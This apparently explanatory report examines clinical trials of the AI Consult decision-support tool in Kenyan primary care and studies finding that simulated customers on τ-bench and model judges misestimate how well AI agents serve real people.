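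In the first results, covering 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. All the clinicians surveyed said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The tool worked this well only after Penda actively encouraged its staff to use it.

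*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o from April to July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and the analysis covered 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

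The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585.

| Treatment failures (invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 4% | 3% |
| Clinic Y | 1% | 0.75% |
| Share of the group's patients at clinic X | 25% | 75% |
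| Overall | 1.75% | 2.44% |

The tool reduces treatment failures in both clinics, but the AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each estimate was very uncertain.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits clearly preferred the records written with AI Consult. With the tool, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this result but omits the finding that the tool did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

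Treatment plans can improve while the effect on patients remains uncertain, because most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway. Suppose that 20% of treatment plans contain an error, that an error doubles the risk of failure, and that 2% of all treatments fail. Reducing errors by 13%, as in the first study, would then prevent about 0.4 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial could not have detected an effect that small.

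Some of the potential benefit also went unused. Expert reviewers considered 92% of the model's advice in 1,000 visits with red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it completely in only 19.5% of those visits and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers considered the officers' handling of the advice unjustified in 71.6% of the visits, presumably often because the officers had ignored part of a good recommendation. The model's advice was better than in Nigeria, but again it was often not fully acted on.

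AI Consult can matter a great deal to an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with the decision to refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such case barely changes the failure rate among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers, and a 14-day follow-up could miss the benefit of the referral.

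The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm. Fourteen patients died or were hospitalized in the group with the tool, and 17 in the group without it, but these numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so a clinic with weaker standards might gain more from the tool.

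Patients never saw the tool and were equally satisfied in both groups. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, and the model cost $0.04 per patient, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that these figures leave out other costs of running the system. A clinic that wants more reliable records at little cost has good evidence for adopting the tool. It is not yet known whether the tool reduces serious illness, which a health ministry might require before paying for it.

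## Customer-service agents tested with simulated customers and with people

The simulated patients in the Oxford trial did much better than the people they stood in for. Developers of customer-service agents also rely on simulated users. These agents can cancel orders and change flights as well as answer questions, so developers want to find mistakes before customers do. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for these agents, a language model plays the customer. In 2026, two research groups replaced the simulated customers with people and found that the scores changed.

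### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in two invented businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, a written company policy, and tools the agent can use to look up or change records. The simulated customer has instructions that the agent cannot see.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to find the order, apply the policy, tell her the savings are 54.04 and 41.64, and process the bottle's return.

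When the conversation ends, a program gives it a score of

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one a correct solution would leave, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise, each factor is 0. The agent and the customer can word the conversation however they like, because the instructions allow only one correct final state. But the program cannot detect every breach of policy. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm still passes.

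A company also needs its agent to succeed every time, so Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75% and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024 GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% on the shop's tasks and a pass^8 just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others rarely.

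Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, reports that leading models now routinely score above 80% on the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

### Why developers simulate customers

Simulation is far cheaper than a study with people. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a conversation between an assistant and a paid participant cost $5.33 for maths tutoring and $6.50 for writing a document. With the best simulated users, a conversation cost $0.09 and $0.10 respectively.

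A developer can also test every new version of an agent with the same simulated customers, whereas a second pilot would involve different people with different problems. Recorded conversations can also be reused, but they cannot respond when a new agent asks a new question. Simulation also means that no real customer is harmed if the agent makes a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong flight.

### One agent with 31 simulators and 451 people

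Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 American participants play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people attempted each task, giving 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in its success rate come from the customers or from chance.

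GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. That 14-point gap is partly luck, because 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, but with 495 conversations per simulator, luck would typically add only about 4 points. With four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, its success rate was below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the role's instructions, since the models did not otherwise behave more like people.

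The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information at the start. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, one participant replied with only a name and postcode, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer in the same task, answered in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested other things to do.

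Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. Their word counts cover every message, not just those that follow an error, so they are only a rough guide to how customers react to mistakes. The difference in success rates does not depend on these counts.

A more capable model can be a less realistic simulated customer. One index combines behaviour, task results and ratings, with 100 meaning a perfect match with people. GPT-4o mini scored 72.1 on it, while the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. To make GPT-5 mini more realistic, the researchers told it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

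### What the ratings and the pass mark missed

After each conversation, participants rated the agent on qualities such as efficiency and smoothness and said whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the task had succeeded, but it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on average, on a scale two points wide, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. A developer who used GPT-5.1 in place of a satisfaction survey would therefore overestimate how much people liked the agent.

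τ-bench's automatic mark had little to do with people's opinions. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Their ratings of the agent's other qualities were almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

This disagreement doesn't show in the totals. If 63.6% of the 495 conversations passed, and participants counted the remaining 67% of those passes as successes, then they saw about 68% of all conversations as successful. That is close to the program's figure, but the two sets of verdicts differ on roughly 230 conversations, or 47%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same averages would differ on about 45%.

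Participants could not see the database, so they sometimes misjudged whether the agent had succeeded. An agent may say that it has exchanged a lamp when it has ordered the wrong replacement, and the customer will be satisfied until the parcel arrives. A participant may also forget part of the instructions and end the conversation satisfied, even though a required change is missing from the database. In other cases the scoring program is less accurate than the participant, for instance when it rejects a second reasonable solution.

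Correct refusals also cause disagreement. When participants said that policy had prevented the agent from helping and that the agent had explained this clearly, the program gave a pass 81% of the time. Following policy is a success for the company, but the customer still leaves without the refund. A company would need to record refusals separately to see how often this happens.

### Participants in four countries

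*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) first tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, using four customer simulators. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore appear to improve an agent by changing the simulated customer.

Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then worked through a selection of 18 tasks, four tasks each. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those on which the agent succeeded in none of five simulated runs to those on which it succeeded in all five. They measured the mismatch with people as

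Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level.

For American participants the mismatch was 15.1 points, but the average success rates were only about 5 points apart (45.2% with people and 50% in simulation) because the errors partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was 0%, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

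Some of the apparent underestimate on hard tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels. If an agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the hardest group. New simulated runs of that task would also give a success rate above zero. This effect is too small to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, but that drop is based on only three tasks.

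The simulated customers matched some groups better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The mismatch was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among participants over 55, with success rates of 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, though only 22 people in the second group were over 55.

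Among participants aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, and the differences between countries were not significant. The mismatch figures for these smaller groups are less reliable because each group has about 40 people, which leaves about 27 attempts per difficulty level. At a success rate near 50%, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 8 points even if the simulator matched people perfectly. The mismatch figures of 18.9 for India and 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English both include some of this noise.

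Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people, often because of ambiguity or misunderstanding. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's use of its tools when customers would benefit more if the agent asked better questions.

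Some of those customer mistakes may come from the study itself, since a participant can misread instructions about an imaginary lamp in a way that a real customer with a broken lamp would not. The success rates with people in both studies may therefore be lower than a company would see in a pilot, and the simulated rates may be less inflated than they look. But real customers may give up sooner than participants who have agreed to finish a task.

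### Model judges and users' satisfaction

Developers also use models to predict whether people will like an answer. In March 2026, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* with a research assistant that reads a scientist's papers and adapts its reports to that person's interests. They first evaluated it with simulated users built from published papers and with a model as judge. It scored best of six systems on three of five measures of report quality.

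The researchers then watched 21 computer scientists use the assistant in 90-minute sessions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that the earlier measures had missed. For example, the assistant sometimes overstated a person's expertise or suggested a focus so narrow that the report would leave out useful work.

Four models then predicted which outputs the participants had disliked. They received the same material as the participants, a definition of each problem and six examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", the most common answer.

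The test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" was right 67% of the time. A useful judge could fail to beat that. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is (0.6 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 67%. But half of the outputs it flags are disliked, compared with a third overall, so a developer would save time by checking the flagged outputs first. Balepur and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard by pairing each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style, and they acknowledge that another prompt or a specially trained model might do better.

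A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models correctly by their average scores over many answers. That may be why WildBench's AI judge ranked the ten agent-trained models of October 2026 in almost the same order as the human voters in that experiment did.

### Wrong levels or wrong rankings

The two studies of τ-bench show that testing agents with simulated customers can produce inaccurate success rates. They cannot show whether it also ranks agents incorrectly, because people talked to only one agent in each study. The ranking could still be correct if, for example, simulation raised every agent's score by 10 points.

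In this invented example, 90% of simulated customers give all the details at the start, but only 40% of people do. The agents' ranking could change if some agents benefit more than others from cooperative customers.

| Success rate (invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gives all the details | 85% | 78% |
| Agent has to ask for them | 45% | 65% |
| Simulated customers overall | 81.0% | 76.7% |
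| People overall | 61.0% | 70.2% |

Agent A leads only if more than 74% of customers give all the details at the start.

Evidence about real rankings comes from tasks other than customer service. Dou and colleagues compared simulated users with 107 people who had used nine assistants. When each simulator was given a profile of a real user's habits, drawn from that person's conversations, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing. Without profiles, it was 0.61 and 0.55.

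These figures cover 27 combinations of assistant and type of task. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak Phi-3 models. A simulator that put those two at the bottom and ordered the rest at random would average a correlation of about 0.52. The correlation of 0.70 is therefore good evidence that simulation can identify poor assistants, but weaker evidence that it can rank good ones.

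*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a November study by a different group, tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as web apps and games. It ranked nine agents by the simulated users' reactions and compared the order with one based on real users' reactions. The two orders were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best simulator on this measure, from Dou and colleagues, scored 0.67, meaning that 30 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the right order and six were reversed. The simulator that matched people best overall scored only 0.44, with ten pairs reversed. The simulator from τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, scored 33 out of 100 on a combined measure of order and score gaps, compared with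 57 for the best.

Nine agents are too few to say which simulator ranks best, and even 0.44 could arise by chance between unrelated rankings. The reference ranking also came from separate sessions, so different tasks may explain some of the reversed pairs. But one example from the study clearly shows how simulation can hide a difference between agents. The task was to make a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the images and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

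Simulated customers are known to give wrong success rates on τ-bench, and it is plausible but untested that they also rank agents wrongly there. Simulation is still sensible for comparing many agents or finding large faults early. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers then test the agents with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. In such a check, if two agents succeed about 64% of the time, a 5-point difference needs roughly 700 conversations per agent to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, or somewhat fewer if both agents get the same tasks. At the $5 to $7 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, comparing two finalists would cost a company $7,000 to $10,000, and testing ten agents would cost five times as much.
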